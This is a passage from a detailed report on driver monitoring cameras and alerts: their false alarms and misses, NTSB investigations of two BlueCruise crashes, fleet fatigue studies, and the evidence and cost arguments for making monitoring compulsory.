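Bends cause a similar problem because the driver looks along the road, which is to one side of where the car is pointing. On a bend with a radius of 100 metres, a point 40 metres further along the road is about 11 degrees to the side. On a hairpin with a radius of 20 metres, a point 20 metres further along is almost 29 degrees off. Software that treats a fixed area straight ahead as "the road" could count this as looking away. Moving the area as the driver steers can avoid the error. The clean laps on What Car?'s loop suggest that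 ordinary country bends need not cause false alerts.

False drowsiness alerts have different causes. The MG repeatedly issued tiredness warnings after five minutes of driving, and the Kia issued a rest alert after a single yawn. *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face* (Carscoops, July 2026) reports reviewers' complaints that systems mistake normal blinking and head movements for drowsiness. These are complaints rather than measurements, but squinting, narrow eyes or a badly chosen eyelid threshold could cause such errors.

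Singing, eating, laughing, sneezing and rubbing the eyes also change the face in ways that can look like a yawn or a long blink. According to Deans and colleagues, Euro NCAP requires carmakers to report how their systems perform during most of these actions, but doesn't require the systems to keep working during them. A car can therefore earn full marks and still give a false alert when the driver sings.

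A blocked camera can cause either kind of error, depending on how the software responds. The Lexus, Kia and Volvo all have the camera on top of the steering column, where an arm can cover it. The Kia and Volvo warned the driver that the camera was blocked, which is the right response when the system can't tell whether the driver is paying attention. The Lexus treated the blocked view as inattention. It also gave repeated warnings until the driver raised the seat enough for the camera to see their eyes.

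### Cameras and steering-wheel sensors

The largest measured difference is between cars that watch the driver and cars that only check for hands on the wheel. The American motoring club AAA (2022) compared two cars of each type, all with assistance that steers and controls speed. AAA researchers drove them round a 24-mile loop of toll road in southern California, behind a second car that watched for hazards. In runs of ten minutes, the drivers took their hands off the wheel and looked away on purpose. Gizmodo Australia gives the results in seconds of distraction:

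| Car | Monitoring | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 Subaru Forester | Camera | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| 2021 Cadillac Escalade | Camera | 7.9 | 6.6 |
| 2020 Tesla Model 3 | Steering wheel | 37.7 | 37.9 |
| 2021 Hyundai Santa Fe | Steering wheel | 74.9 | 77.6 |

The averages for the two types differ by about 50 seconds, which matches AAA's figure for how much sooner the cameras gave an alert. At 100 km/h, the Subaru would travel about 160 metres before its daytime alert, and the Hyundai 2.1 kilometres. Darkness made little difference to either type, as expected of cameras with their own infrared lamps.

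The gap is large enough to be convincing even with only four cars. It shows which method is better at catching a driver who has stopped watching the road, but it is weaker evidence about current models, because all four cars are at least five years old and AAA chose the Tesla only because it was available. The comparison also didn't measure false alarms, so a system that warned constantly would have had the best times.

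### Two fatal crashes with hands-free driving

The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, recovered second-by-second records of what a camera system registered in two crashes in 2024. It published them in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Both crashes involved a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed on approved motorways. Drivers can take their hands off the wheel but must keep watching the road, and the system gives its first warning after they look away for five seconds.

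In San Antonio, Texas, one of the Fords hit a stationary car at 120 km/h on a February night and killed its driver. The monitor recorded where the Ford driver looked in the last five seconds:

| Seconds before impact | Driver looking at | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| 5.0 to 3.6 | Touchscreen | 1.4 seconds |
| 3.6 to 3.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
| 3.2 to 1.6 | Touchscreen | 1.6 seconds |
| 1.6 to 1.2 | Road | 0.4 seconds |
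| 1.2 to 0.2 | Touchscreen | 1.0 second |
| 0.2 to 0 | Road | 0.2 seconds |

The driver spent four of the five seconds looking at the screen, which was probably showing directions to a charging station. The system still classified him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence, and gave no warning. Each brief look at the road had restarted its five-second timer.

The system had warned the driver 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, which meets Euro NCAP's definition of short distraction, 10 seconds in 30.

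The two-second buffer described earlier would also have triggered a warning. Even if it had been full five seconds before the crash, it would have emptied during the second look at the screen, 2.2 seconds and about 73 metres before impact. That might have been too late to avoid the crash, but the driver could have started to brake or steer. With the earlier glances included, the warning would probably have come sooner.

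The second crash happened a week later in Philadelphia, at 3:16 in the morning. The Ford was travelling at 117 km/h through roadworks with a limit of 72 km/h, and hit two stationary cars, killing their drivers. The monitor had given one warning, 26 seconds before the crash. For the last five seconds, it recorded that the Ford driver's eyes were on the road and classified her as attentive with high confidence.

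A picture the camera took two seconds before impact shows the driver sitting upright with her eyes open, holding a dark object at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators suspected it was a phone, so they put another driver in the same position in the same model of car. When he looked at a phone held there, upright or sideways, the system consistently recorded him as looking through the windscreen. The camera sits on the steering column and points at the face, so it can't see anything between the top of the wheel and the windscreen.

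NTSB could not examine the phone and considers phone use likely but not certain. The driver had also been drinking. A hospital test about three and a half hours after the crash found an alcohol level of 0.126 grams per decilitre, above the legal impairment standard of 0.08, and a later test found cannabis. She may therefore have been looking at the road but failed to react, which the monitor would also have recorded as attention.

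More accurate eye tracking would not have prevented either miss. In San Antonio, the system measured the driver's gaze well enough but applied a poor rule to it, so the fix requires a software change. In Philadelphia, it measured the gaze direction correctly, but a phone and the road can lie in the same direction. Fixing that requires a way to detect the phone, such as a camera with a wider or different view.

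The NTSB still regards Ford's approach as better than relying on the steering wheel alone, as the Teslas in its earlier investigations did. In one of those Tesla crashes, in Mountain View, California, the driver was playing a game on his phone. In others, investigators had to infer inattention from the driver's failure to react to an obvious hazard.

Crash investigations can't show how often monitors fail, because nobody investigates the trips that end safely. Even after a crash, investigators may have little evidence. Ford's monitor stores only the five seconds before an impact, and in the San Antonio crash, a separate module that should have recorded the view of the road from the car saved nothing. American law doesn't require carmakers to record any of this data.

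Ratings of these systems are not a substitute for error rates. The NTSB notes that Consumer Reports and the IIHS, which both rate assisted driving, disagree about some cars.

### Eyes on the road, mind elsewhere

Even a system that measured gaze perfectly and detected every phone would miss some cases, because a driver can have their eyes on the road while their mind wanders, or look at a hazard without noticing it.

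Assisted driving makes mind-wandering more likely because watching a machine that rarely needs help is dull. The NTSB cites decades of research from several industries showing that people are bad at this kind of monitoring. Deans and colleagues quote a review for the American road-safety regulator, which found that drivers supervising automation often reacted late to an emerging threat even with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel.

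The clearest evidence that a driver is paying attention is a response to something on the road, such as easing off the accelerator when brake lights come on ahead. When the car controls its own speed, an attentive driver doesn't need to respond, so a lack of response is little evidence of inattention until the car fails to brake, and by then a warning may be too late.

No sensor has been shown to detect cognitive distraction reliably in ordinary driving. The results that look most promising come from controlled experiments, in which researchers know when they have given the driver something to think about. Qiu and colleagues, for example, combined video, heart rate and skin conductance to estimate how demanding a driving scenario was. Heart rate might rise at a demanding junction as well as when a private worry takes the driver's mind off the road, and it may not rise at all during daydreaming.

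The EU also considered the technology for detecting non-visual distraction too immature, so it limited its distraction rule to visual distraction. Euro NCAP lists cognitive distraction as a possible addition between 2029 and 2032. Until then, the absence of a warning shows at best that the driver's eyes are open and pointing forwards.

A drowsy driver whose attention lapses before their eyelids droop can fall into the same gap, especially when the car is steering.

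### Fleet systems and human review

Lorry and bus operators often buy cameras separately and fit them to existing vehicles. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute compared three such cameras, from Motive, Samsara and Lytx, by performing six kinds of behaviour and counting how often each gave the correct alert. The institute later tested a fourth, from Nauto. The institute's *AI Dash Cam Performance Testing* (2025) covers six risky behaviours in a heavy lorry and five manoeuvres in a lighter vehicle, all chosen by the sponsor.

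These tests partly fill the gap that Deans and colleagues identified, but they measure only whether a system detects staged behaviour, not how often it gives false alarms over a working day. Work Truck's *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (2025) reports that Nauto's system detected 100% of smartphone distraction and describes the test as "real-world driving", but the institute's own summary describes a test-track experiment. A perfect score on a test track is a good sign, but drivers hiding a phone from their employer will make it harder to see than a researcher does.

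Many fleet systems add human review. Three of the five add-on products that Deans and colleagues compare send events to trained staff. With Seeing Machines' Guardian, for example, analysts check each risky event the system captures and notify the fleet manager if they confirm that the driver was fatigued.

The share of alerts that analysts confirm would be a direct estimate of precision on the road. No independent figure appears to have been published, and Deans and colleagues found no independent data on whether systems with analyst review perform better. Any published figure for confirmed alerts would need careful interpretation because analysts judge the same video that triggered the alert.

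Analysts don't find missed detections because they only see events that the software has flagged. If one minute of driving in a thousand is drowsy and the system catches half of those minutes, an analyst would have to watch about 33 hours of unflagged video, on average, to find one missed minute. An operator could still have a random sample of unflagged video reviewed occasionally, and this would be the most useful check available.

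Human review also does little to spare the driver false alarms, because the alarm usually sounds straight away. It mainly keeps false alerts off the driver's record and out of the manager's inbox.

London's buses will soon produce far more of this kind of data. British Safety Council's *TfL to roll out anti fatigue eye tracking tech on London buses* reports that the city's transport authority has added fatigue detection to its bus safety standard. The system alerts drivers with a sound and a vibration, and almost immediately alerts the operator's control team, who can check whether the driver is fit to continue. According to an outline from the National Road Safety Conference, the trial behind it aimed to measure whether the technology and better fatigue management helped. It covered more than 450 buses from all eight London operators for six months and included a comparison group. If the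 operators recorded what each driver said when the control team called, they could estimate how many alerts were correct.

### Drivers who switch it off

False alarms also cause missed detections when they lead drivers to switch the system off. The magazine What Car? says many systems are annoying enough for drivers to turn them off, but gives no figure. Its consumer editor, Claire Evans, wants Euro NCAP to penalise carmakers whose systems give false warnings, according to GB News' *British drivers turning off EU car safety features*.

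The best available figure for how many drivers turn off their monitoring system is 4%, much lower than reports of drivers doing so suggest. It comes from an IIHS survey of Subaru owners whose cars had the DriverFocus camera system. Those who had turned it off in their profile settings did so mainly because they found it annoying and it gave too many alerts. Most owners thought the system made them safer.

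Subaru owners reported false alarms, but *Subaru drivers' experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* concludes that misunderstandings distorted their impressions. Some owners were wrong about what should set off a distraction alert. For example, a driver who looks at the touchscreen for several seconds may consider the warning false even though the system worked as designed. Owners' complaints are therefore a poor measure of the false alarm rate, though they are useful for judging whether people will put up with the system.

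The 4% may not apply to new European cars. A Subaru owner can switch the warnings off once and they stay off, whereas EU rules require them to come back on every time the car starts. Some annoyed drivers will leave them on, and others will switch them off at the start of every trip. A European survey would have to measure how often drivers switch the warnings off and how many leave the sound on but ignore it.

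The share of drivers who turn a system off can matter more than a moderate difference in sensitivity. Suppose one system detects 60% of dangerous episodes and 4% of drivers turn it off, while another detects 80% but annoys 40% of drivers into turning it off. If all drivers are equally at risk, the first system detects 58% of episodes among all drivers and the second only 48%.

Drivers aren't all equally at risk. According to the Subaru study, people who get many alerts would probably benefit most from the system, because many of those alerts are correct. If these people are also the most likely to switch it off, then even if only 4% of drivers do so, that group could include a disproportionate share of the most distracted drivers.

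Other drivers trick the monitor and keep the assistance running. Carscoops reported in June 2026 that drivers were using a $10 doll's head to fool Tesla's system so they could doze off. Unlike switching off an annoying warning, this gives the car false evidence that a person is watching the road.

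## Whether monitoring prevents crashes

A driver monitoring system can detect danger accurately and still prevent few crashes. Most systems only warn, so the driver has to act on the warning, and a sleepy driver half an hour from home may decide to keep going.

### From detection to a safer driver

A warning prevents a crash only if the system detects the dangerous state in time, the driver notices the warning and acts on it, and the action removes the danger. The table starts with 1,000 crashes that drowsiness would cause if no car had monitoring. The probabilities are invented.

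| Step | Chance of success | Crashes still preventable |
|---|---|---|
| The system detects drowsiness in time | 70% | 700 |
| The driver notices the warning | 90% | 630 |
| The driver acts on it, for example by stopping to sleep | 30% | 189 |
| The action removes the danger | 70% | 132 |

The system detects 70% of the dangerous cases but prevents only 13% of drowsiness crashes. If drowsiness causes a tenth of all crashes, it prevents 1.3% of all crashes. Raising detection to 95% would prevent 18% of drowsiness crashes, while doubling the share of drivers who act would prevent 26%.

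Each percentage applies only to the cases that passed the previous step, so figures from separate studies can't simply be multiplied. For example, the sleepiest drivers may be the easiest to detect but the least likely to respond to a warning.

Unlike a drowsy driver, a distracted driver can act on a warning in less than a second. Looking up from a phone makes the driver safer immediately, but they may look down again ten seconds later.

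### Alarms in an Australian lorry fleet

In the best-known fleet study, published in 2017, Michael Fitzharris, Sara Liu and colleagues analysed records from an Australian haulage company that had fitted Seeing Machines' cameras to its lorries. Seeing Machines summarises the study in *The importance of real-time in-cab and external feedback in managing fatigue* (2025).

A fatigue event counted only if it included at least 1.5 seconds with the driver's eyes closed. At first the cameras recorded these events without alerting the driver. Later, they also alerted the driver with a sound and a vibrating seat. In the last stage, analysts at Seeing Machines told the driver's company as soon as they had confirmed an event, and the company could call the driver and suggest a break or send a replacement.

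| Stage | Trips with a fatigue event | Events per 1,000 hours | Reduction after adjustment for hours driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent recording | 3.74% | 56 | – |
| Alarm to the driver | 1.3% | 17.9 | 66% |
| Alarm, and company informed | 0.18% | 1.3 | 94% |

The study covered 342 lorries and about 1.1 million hours, but it had no separate control group. The baseline was the silent stage, which involved only 16 lorries. In those 16 lorries, events fell by 69% with alarms and 97% with company feedback, so the growth of the fleet doesn't explain the improvement. Other changes at the company over those years might explain part of it. Seeing Machines paid for the study, employed one of its authors and decided which events counted.

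The share of trips with any event fell by 65%, about as much as the total number of events. An alarm sounds only after an event has begun, so it can prevent later events on a trip but not the first. Waking drivers up was therefore probably not the alarms' main effect. Drivers may have slept more or taken breaks earlier to avoid setting off the alarm, or the company may have given them easier trips. Some may have learned to avoid detection, for example by wearing sunglasses that block infrared light.

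Informing the company cut the remaining events by 83%. The researchers didn't know what the company did with the information, but the company already had a strong safety programme. Private drivers have no dispatcher, so the 66% reduction is more relevant to ordinary cars. Even that figure came from drivers who knew their employer had installed the camera.

Collecting monitoring data doesn't help if the employer ignores it. According to Heavy Duty Trucking's account of the NTSB's findings on a Greyhound bus crash, the monitoring system had recorded 71 risky events for the driver in the previous year. The driver was on a list of the company's 20 worst drivers, but Greyhound had no policy on using the system to improve driving.

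A smaller Australian trial had a better comparison, following 21 drivers with the alarms on and off over four weeks and 2,734 drives. Fitzharris, Lenné and colleagues report in *Safety use case analysis and likely benefits of DMS* (2026) that the alarms reduced fatigue events by 55% and harsh braking by 48%. The braking result is especially useful because drivers can't improve it by hiding their eyes from the camera. Most of the drivers (81%) did not find the alarms annoying.

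This is probably the randomised trial that NRMA, an Australian motoring organisation, describes in its account of research on Optalert, Guardian and other devices. One of the other devices measured heart rate through the steering wheel, but it lost so much data when drivers moved their hands that it never gave a heart-rate alarm, even though driving was visibly impaired. The Australian Automobile Association's *New research delivers guide for using fatigue-detection devices in vehicles* reports that the most effective devices monitored the eyes and sounded the alarm early enough for drivers to act.

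### Fewer events or fewer crashes

Seeing Machines claims that its Guardian system reduces fatigue events by 93% and distracted driving by 68%. Deans and colleagues note that the company doesn't specify how it got these figures. The 93% figure probably comes from an earlier study of the same technology in South Africa, which reported a 93.2% reduction. Seeing Machines also cites the 2017 study to call a reduction of more than 90% "proven", which is too strong a word for the results of a before-and-after comparison at one company.

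The company has since released figures from three American fleets. Transport Topics' *Seeing Machines Releases Safety Results for Fatigue, Distraction Monitoring System* reports that microsleeps fell by 100%, 75% and 71%, and phone distraction by 100%, 97% and 77%. In a small fleet, a 100% reduction could mean going from three microsleeps to none.

All these percentages are reductions in events, and crashes may fall by much less. Suppose a fleet has 1,000 fatigue events a year. In 900 of them, a mildly tired driver's eyes close briefly, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash. The other 100 involve exhausted drivers, each with a 1 in 500 chance. If alarms prevent all the mild events and none of the severe ones, events fall by 90% but expected crashes fall by 31%.

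Counting crashes directly would avoid this problem. Deans and colleagues consider fleets well suited to such a study because an operator can install the system and change little else, but they warn that it would need a large sample, since crashes are rare.

A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 lorries, each driving 100,000 km a year, would have ten fatigue crashes a year at a rate of one per 10 million km. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction, researchers would need about 150 fatigue crashes in the period without alarms. The fleet would take 15 years to reach that number, and the comparison would need another 15 years with alarms. With 15,000 lorries, researchers could complete both periods in two years.

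### Insurance claims and crash counts

Insurers have enough data to look for smaller effects. *2015–23 Mazda advanced driver assistance systems* (2025), from the IIHS's sister organisation, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), compares claims for Mazdas with different driver assistance packages. It covers 11.3 million insured vehicle years (one vehicle year is one car insured for one year). The researchers adjusted for differences such as the driver's age, the state and the model.

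Packages with more driver assistance features were generally associated with fewer insurance claims. IIHS's *Safety benefits stack up from driver assistance features* (2026) reports that claims for damage to other people's property were 13% lower with the most basic package, which had automatic braking and collision warning, and 39% lower with the most comprehensive one. The package that added Driver Attention Alert, Mazda's warning for tired or inattentive drivers, was the exception, with no further reduction in claims.

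This measured result is disappointing, but it is weak evidence about driver-facing cameras because Mazda's alert uses the forward camera and other vehicle data. The alert becomes active only after about 20 minutes at 41–86 mph (roughly 65–140 km/h) and may not work without clear lane markings. IIHS suggests it may have been active too rarely to affect claims.

The study could also have missed a small benefit. The package that added the alert accounted for 5% of the data, or about 560,000 vehicle years. At 6 claims per 100 vehicle years, that would be about 34,000 claims, and chance could move the total by about 1% either way. If drowsiness causes 3% of claims and the alert prevents a fifth of those, total claims would fall by 0.6%, which is too little to distinguish from chance. HLDI's data doesn't include the type of crash, so the researchers couldn't look at likely drowsiness crashes separately.

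Lane-departure warnings are a useful comparison because they too depend on the driver's response. USDOT's *Empirical Study Found Trucks with Lane Departure Warning Technology Had 21 Percent...* (2024) reports that, in three years of data from 117 American truck fleets, trucks with the warning crashed 21% less often than those without it. This is encouraging, though the trucks with the warning may also have been newer or had more careful operators.

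Older results for cars were less favourable. In 2012, Automotive Fleet reported that HLDI had found higher claim rates for Buick and Mercedes models with lane-departure warning. Claim rates were lower for Volvos with the warning, but those cars also had automatic braking. HLDI's Matt Moore suggested that frequent false alarms might have led drivers to ignore the warnings or switch them off.

No published study appears to have compared crash rates in otherwise similar cars with and without a driver-facing camera. Fitzharris and colleagues, who strongly favour monitoring, call field trials "an urgent priority".

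### What drowsy drivers do after a warning

A warning can make a driver more alert, but it can't replace sleep. In Brown and colleagues' simulator experiment, alerts improved driving without making people feel significantly less sleepy. Jamson and Merat (2017) tested rumble strips, chevrons painted on the road and electronic signs on 33 drivers in a simulator. All three made drivers more alert, but the effect was fairly weak and possibly short-lived.

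A warning that restores alertness only briefly may still give the driver time to find somewhere to stop. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 8 kilometres in five minutes, which is enough to reach a nearby rest area. If the driver opens a window and carries on instead, the danger will soon return. In an older article in Heavy Duty Trucking, Rae Taylor of Australia's road transport commission said that the only effective solution was to stop and sleep, "which is not always possible".

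There is little good evidence on how many drivers stop after a drowsiness warning. Fitzharris and colleagues cite their earlier report, which suggests that 20% or fewer would respond appropriately to a simple one. They think warnings that escalate and combine sound, symbols and vibration work better, but say the improvement is hard to measure in real driving.

Drivers also have to believe the warning, since those who don't think they're drowsy have little reason to stop. In the IIHS survey of Subaru owners, about a third had received a "take a break" warning in the previous 30 days, according to The Auto Channel's *IIHS Study Reveals Subaru Owners Overwhelmingly Use DriverFocus Driver Monitoring System* (2025). Many said they hadn't been drowsy, while 12% reported a warning when they were about to fall asleep. The first group may have been right or may have underestimated their sleepiness.

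Professional drivers may believe a warning but be unable to afford a break. In the Australian interview study *I'm Not Right to Drive, but I Drove out the Gate*, all 44 participants, including truck drivers and transport managers, considered fatigue an issue in their industry. They often raised financial losses when they discussed its risks.

Some drivers may set off when they are too tired because they trust the alarm to wake them. Laurence Hartley, a professor quoted in the same older Heavy Duty Trucking article, warned that devices could make matters worse if drivers relied on them instead of managing their own fatigue. Even a modest increase in drowsy driving could outweigh the benefit of the warnings. If warnings prevented 13% of drowsiness crashes, as in the table, but people drove drowsy 20% more often, those crashes would rise by about 4%.

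Fatigue events became much rarer in the Australian lorry fleet, so reliance on the alarm can't have been a dominant effect there. But those drivers' employer was watching them, and someone driving home alone at night might be more tempted to rely on the alarm.

### What distracted drivers do after a warning

Distraction warnings seem to have a modest and brief effect. Automotive World's *Smart Eye and Greater Than reveal the extent to which ADDW alerts...* reports that alerts reduced fleet drivers' estimated crash risk by about 10% on average, and that the risk was generally back to its earlier level after two minutes. The camera supplier and the risk-analysis company that did the study published these results.

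If a driver got one alert an hour and the full 10% reduction lasted for two minutes, the hour's risk would fall by only 0.3%, assuming risk was otherwise constant. The benefit could be larger because the alerts come at unusually dangerous moments. However, drivers usually look up eventually without an alert, so some of the reduction would probably have happened anyway.

Longer-term results vary between drivers. Fitzharris and colleagues describe a study of 373 van drivers in Ireland who made about a million trips over 22 months. Warnings cut distraction events by more than 50% for half of the drivers and by less for the rest, but had little effect on phone use or fatigued driving. This may be because a warning can correct a momentary lapse but not a habit, and a driver who has decided to answer a message already knows they are looking away.

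Drivers can also learn to avoid alerts without paying more attention, for example by glancing up just often enough to restart the monitor's timer. The Ford driver in San Antonio did something similar in the last five seconds before his crash, though nobody knows whether he was trying to avoid a warning. If researchers count only alerts, this adaptation will look like an improvement. They also need the total time drivers spend looking away to tell whether drivers have become more attentive.

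### Braking earlier and stopping the car

Automatic braking doesn't need the driver to respond. In a study by Cicchino that Fitzharris and colleagues cite, collision warnings alone reduced front-to-rear injury crashes by 20%, automatic braking alone by 45%, and the two together by 56%.

Most of that benefit comes without driver monitoring, so monitoring should get credit only for what it adds. Deans and colleagues explain that Euro NCAP encourages cars to react at least 0.2 seconds earlier when the driver is distracted or drowsy. At 100 km/h, a car travels 5.6 metres in that time. If it brakes from that speed at 8 m/s², starting 0.2 seconds earlier would just prevent a collision that would otherwise happen at 34 km/h, or reduce the impact speed from 60 km/h to about 49 km/h.

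These are calculations, and the real effect on crashes is unknown. Automatic braking also works less well in some of the conditions where drowsiness is common. Another study by Cicchino found that automatic braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 30% overall but had no effect in the dark or above 50 mph (80 km/h). Lane keeping may help more when a sleeping driver drifts off the road. Fitzharris and colleagues cite one estimate that it reduces lane-departure crashes by 30% and another that it reduces road departures by 50%.

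A controlled stop is the only one of these measures that could deal fully with an unconscious driver. How much it could help depends on how often medical emergencies cause crashes, and estimates vary widely. Fitzharris and colleagues cite 1.3% of crashes in an American study and 5.6% of hospitalised road users in South Australia, but they found 12.9% in their own sample of serious-injury crashes in Victoria, Australia. They know of no data on how well emergency stopping works on real roads.

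### Shifts and driving hours

Better shift schedules and limits on driving hours can prevent drowsiness before a sensor has to detect it. In the invented example, warnings prevented 13% of drowsiness crashes. A roster change that cut drowsy driving by a fifth would prevent about 20%, if the remaining drowsy drives were no more dangerous than before.

The Dutch road-safety research institute SWOV (2021) concludes that rules on driving and rest times can help if companies and drivers comply. But compliance doesn't guarantee sleep, because a driver may spend a rest period looking after children or trying to sleep in a noisy cab at noon. *Unravelling the Complexity of Irregular Shiftwork, Fatigue and Sleep Health* lists irregular shifts, long hours, high mileage and violations of the hours rules as causes of poor sleep.

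*Factors Associated with Fatigued Driving among Australian Truck Drivers* argues that measures aimed only at individual drivers are unlikely to change much. It recommends better rosters, a review of the rules on driving and rest, and more places for trucks to stop. More stopping places would also make drowsiness warnings more useful, because drivers can follow advice to rest only if they have somewhere to stop.

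Hours rules for lorry drivers don't cover a nurse driving home from a night shift, because the drive isn't part of the job. Shorter shifts or a paid taxi home would help. Without either, the car may be the only thing that can warn the nurse that they are drowsy.

### The case for making monitoring compulsory

Michael Fitzharris says there is a compelling case for rapidly adopting driver monitoring technology (Monash University, *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries*). He bases this on the 2026 forecast, which he made with Mike Lenné of Seeing Machines and others.

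Distraction or drowsiness contributed to an estimated 39.3% of serious-injury crashes in Victoria, based on detailed crash investigations. On the assumption that systems meeting Euro NCAP's 2026 protocol would prevent 70% of these crashes or make them less severe, the systems would spare about 40,000 people in the state a serious injury over 30 years, as new cars replaced old ones. The benefits would be worth about 22 times the cost.

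The 70% figure is an assumption, and it looks much too high. It is based partly on studies in which warnings reduced fatigue events, but crashes may not fall by as much. It is also based on studies of automatic braking and lane keeping, which many cars would have without driver monitoring. Euro NCAP recommends a sensitivity of only 40% for drowsiness, and a system that misses most drowsy episodes is unlikely to prevent 70% of drowsiness crashes, even if it warns some of the missed drivers later in the trip.

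However, the system could pay for itself at well below 70% effectiveness. It costs only about 117 Australian dollars per car, and the forecast benefits are proportional to effectiveness, so on the same assumptions it would break even if it prevented just over 3% of the relevant crashes. That is well below the 13% in the invented chain, and even mediocre warnings might achieve it. Lenné supplied the cost estimates, but at about twice the price and 10% effectiveness, the benefits would still be 1.5 times the costs.

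Drivers' acceptance of monitoring also supports a mandate. IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten owners use the system most or all of the time.

### The case against

The main argument against a mandate is that it imposes a burden on everyone for a benefit nobody has measured. In 2021, SWOV considered in-vehicle technology promising but its overall effects unknown, and the Mazda claims data since then has not shown a benefit from attention alerts.

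The forecast also leaves out the cost of false alarms. At Euro NCAP's recommended rates, a driver could get about 200 false alarms a year. If we value the nuisance of each at 5 cents, the total would be 10 dollars a year, or 150 dollars over a car's 15-year life, which is more than the equipment costs. Claire Evans's call to penalise carmakers for false warnings supports improving the systems rather than abandoning them.

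Hartley's objection is more fundamental, because a device that encourages tired people to drive could do harm even if it never gave a false alarm. Researchers who favour better rosters have a related concern, that employers will focus on detecting drowsiness instead of changing the shifts that cause it. Neither objection rules out a mandate, but both are good reasons to keep enforcing limits on driving hours.

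Because the break-even point is low, the case for compulsory monitoring is stronger than the direct evidence alone suggests. The case is strongest for cameras that also make the car brake or correct its steering earlier, because some of their benefit doesn't depend on persuading a tired driver to stop. It is much weaker for systems that only display a coffee-cup warning. A regulator that requires either kind could also require carmakers to record which cars have it and whether it is switched on, so that insurers can compare the cars' crash rates.
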